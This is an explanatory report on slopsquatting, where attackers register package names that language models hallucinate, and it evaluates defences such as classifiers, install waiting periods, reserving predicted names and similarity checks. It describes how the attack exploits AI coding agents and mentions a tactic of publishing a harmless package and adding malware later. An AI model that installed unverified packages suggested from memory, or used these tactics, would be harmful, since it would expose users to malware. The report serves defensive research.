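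Raj and Sahu tried to measure how many hallucinated names an existence check misses. Two Llama models proposed 823 package names, and their detector flagged 179 of them. Of the flagged names, 89 were not on PyPI. The other 90 were registered, but a classifier labelled their PyPI records suspicious. They conclude that about half of the hallucinated names already belonged to squats or poor-quality lookalikes.

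The data don't support that conclusion, because the 90 flags were not inspected. One name, PIL, accounts for 36 of them. Programmers write "import PIL" after installing the well-known package Pillow, so the code was probably correct. Counting similar cases, such as faiss and skimage, at least 54 of the 90 flags were import names of established projects. The detector had a table of such names but consulted it only when PyPI had no package under the import name. This was deliberate, because otherwise an attacker could register a package under an import name and the detector would accept it.

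That leaves at most 36 of the 179 flags, a fifth, that could be hallucinated names registered by squatters, and some of those will be ordinary small projects. An existence check would have missed all of them, but nobody knows how many were dangerous.

### Classifiers

Raj and Sahu trained a classifier on ten features of a package and its name, including the name's length, its similarity to popular names, the number of maintainers and whether the package links to GitHub. The last two supply 82% of the classifier's signal. A one-line rule that flags any package with no listed maintainer and no GitHub link did as well as the full classifier (average F1 scores of 0.99 and 0.98).

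Both scores are less impressive than they look, since each model's test set had only two to twelve hallucinated names. PyPI also rarely shows a package's maintainers to outsiders, so the rule may depend mostly on the GitHub link, which a squatter can easily add. Raj and Sahu didn't test their classifier against an attacker who tries to look legitimate.

Hillah and colleagues tested rules on 1,734 programs from six models. The rules flag packages that are less than 180 days old and also have a single release, no named author or almost no description. After the researchers allowed for import names, the models had hallucinated no packages on 189 ordinary programming tasks. On 100 tasks that asked for obscure or invented libraries, the rules added ten flags to those from the existence check. All ten were for two real packages, and the researchers don't claim that either is malicious. The prompts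 had named both packages, so the models were doing what the user asked.

These tests show that a classifier can flag packages that an existence check accepts, but not that it can tell a squatter's package from a new, legitimate one, which tends to have just as little history.

### Waiting periods for new packages

Some installers, including pnpm for JavaScript and uv for Python, let users refuse releases younger than a chosen age. The delay is meant to give others time to find any malware first.

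Nobody can yet say how many slopsquatting attacks a wait would have stopped, because Churilov's data contain one attack and not how long it stayed online. Older package attacks give a rough idea:

- A wait of a week or a month would have ended too early for more than half of the packages that Ohm and colleagues collected, since the median time to a public report was 67 days.
- A seven-day wait would probably have blocked the second batch of 25 crossenv packages but not the first 11, which were online for about two weeks.
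- Even a wait of one day would have blocked nine of the first ten packages in the August 2026 campaign.
- The fake jellyfish package stayed up for almost a year, longer than any practical wait.

Short waits should work better now than these older cases suggest, because security companies scan new packages automatically and PyPI handles most malware reports within a day.

Models may keep suggesting the same name for months, so a slopsquatter can also publish a harmless package, let it age and add the malware later, as some attackers on npm already do. A waiting period that starts at the package's newest release handles this better than one that starts at its first, because each new version restarts the wait.

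For hallucinated names, a better limit might be the model's knowledge cutoff. If a model working from memory suggests a package created after its training data ended, it has either guessed the name or learned it from somewhere other than the package itself. An installer could refuse such packages unless the agent had found them by searching or the user had asked for them. All 25 names that outsiders registered in Churilov's study would have failed this test, including the one that carried malware. The rule wouldn't catch names squatted before the cutoff, and its effect on everyday work is untested.

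### Reserving predicted names

A registry can query the models itself, collect the names they hallucinate and prevent anyone from registering them. PyPI could already do this, since its administrators keep a list of banned names. Defensive domain registration uses the same idea, but a registry can ban a package name without paying for it.

PyPI's security team didn't say which 41 names on Churilov's disclosed list its existing rules left open to registration. The number suggests that those rules already blocked most of the list, but the list had several faults:

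- It was supposed to contain 109 PyPI names, but the stored data gave 121 when Churilov checked them later.
- Twenty-six of the 121 were correct import names of real packages.
- Three belonged to packages that already existed, and one was an error by the program that extracted the names.
- Three more had an unclear status.

Only 88 of the 121 names remained after these checks. If PyPI reviewed all 121, an outsider could register between 8 and 41 of the 88, depending on how many of the 33 discarded names were among the 41 that could be registered. Churilov has asked PyPI for the details.

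The 26 import names may be worth banning even though no model made them up. Programmers often try to install a package under its module's name, as Tschacher's experiment showed.

Banning registration of the 104 names that all five models hallucinated would protect many users, because those names account for 42% of the hallucinated mentions, and it would affect few developers. However, it wouldn't have stopped the one confirmed attack, which used a name outside that group. Banning all 2,282 names would have stopped the attack, but it would also have blocked 24 other registrations. Many of those may be honest projects whose owners would have had to choose another name.

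The list would also need constant updating. On average, two of the five models shared only 22% of their combined hallucinated names, so each new model would add many more. Registries could choose names for the list better from their own logs of failed requests.

### Similarity to existing names

A registry could instead refuse any new name that looks too much like an existing one. Many hallucinated names are too different from any real package name for this to work, and the ones that are similar don't stand out.

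Churilov counts about 4.2 million names on npm, so an ordinary new name there is also likely to be within two edits of an existing one. A registry that refused every such name would turn away a large share of honest developers, especially those who wanted short names.

Comparing new names only with popular packages would cause fewer false alarms but also catch fewer hallucinated names. It would miss a name that combines two real ones, such as react-codeshift, which is several edits away from either.
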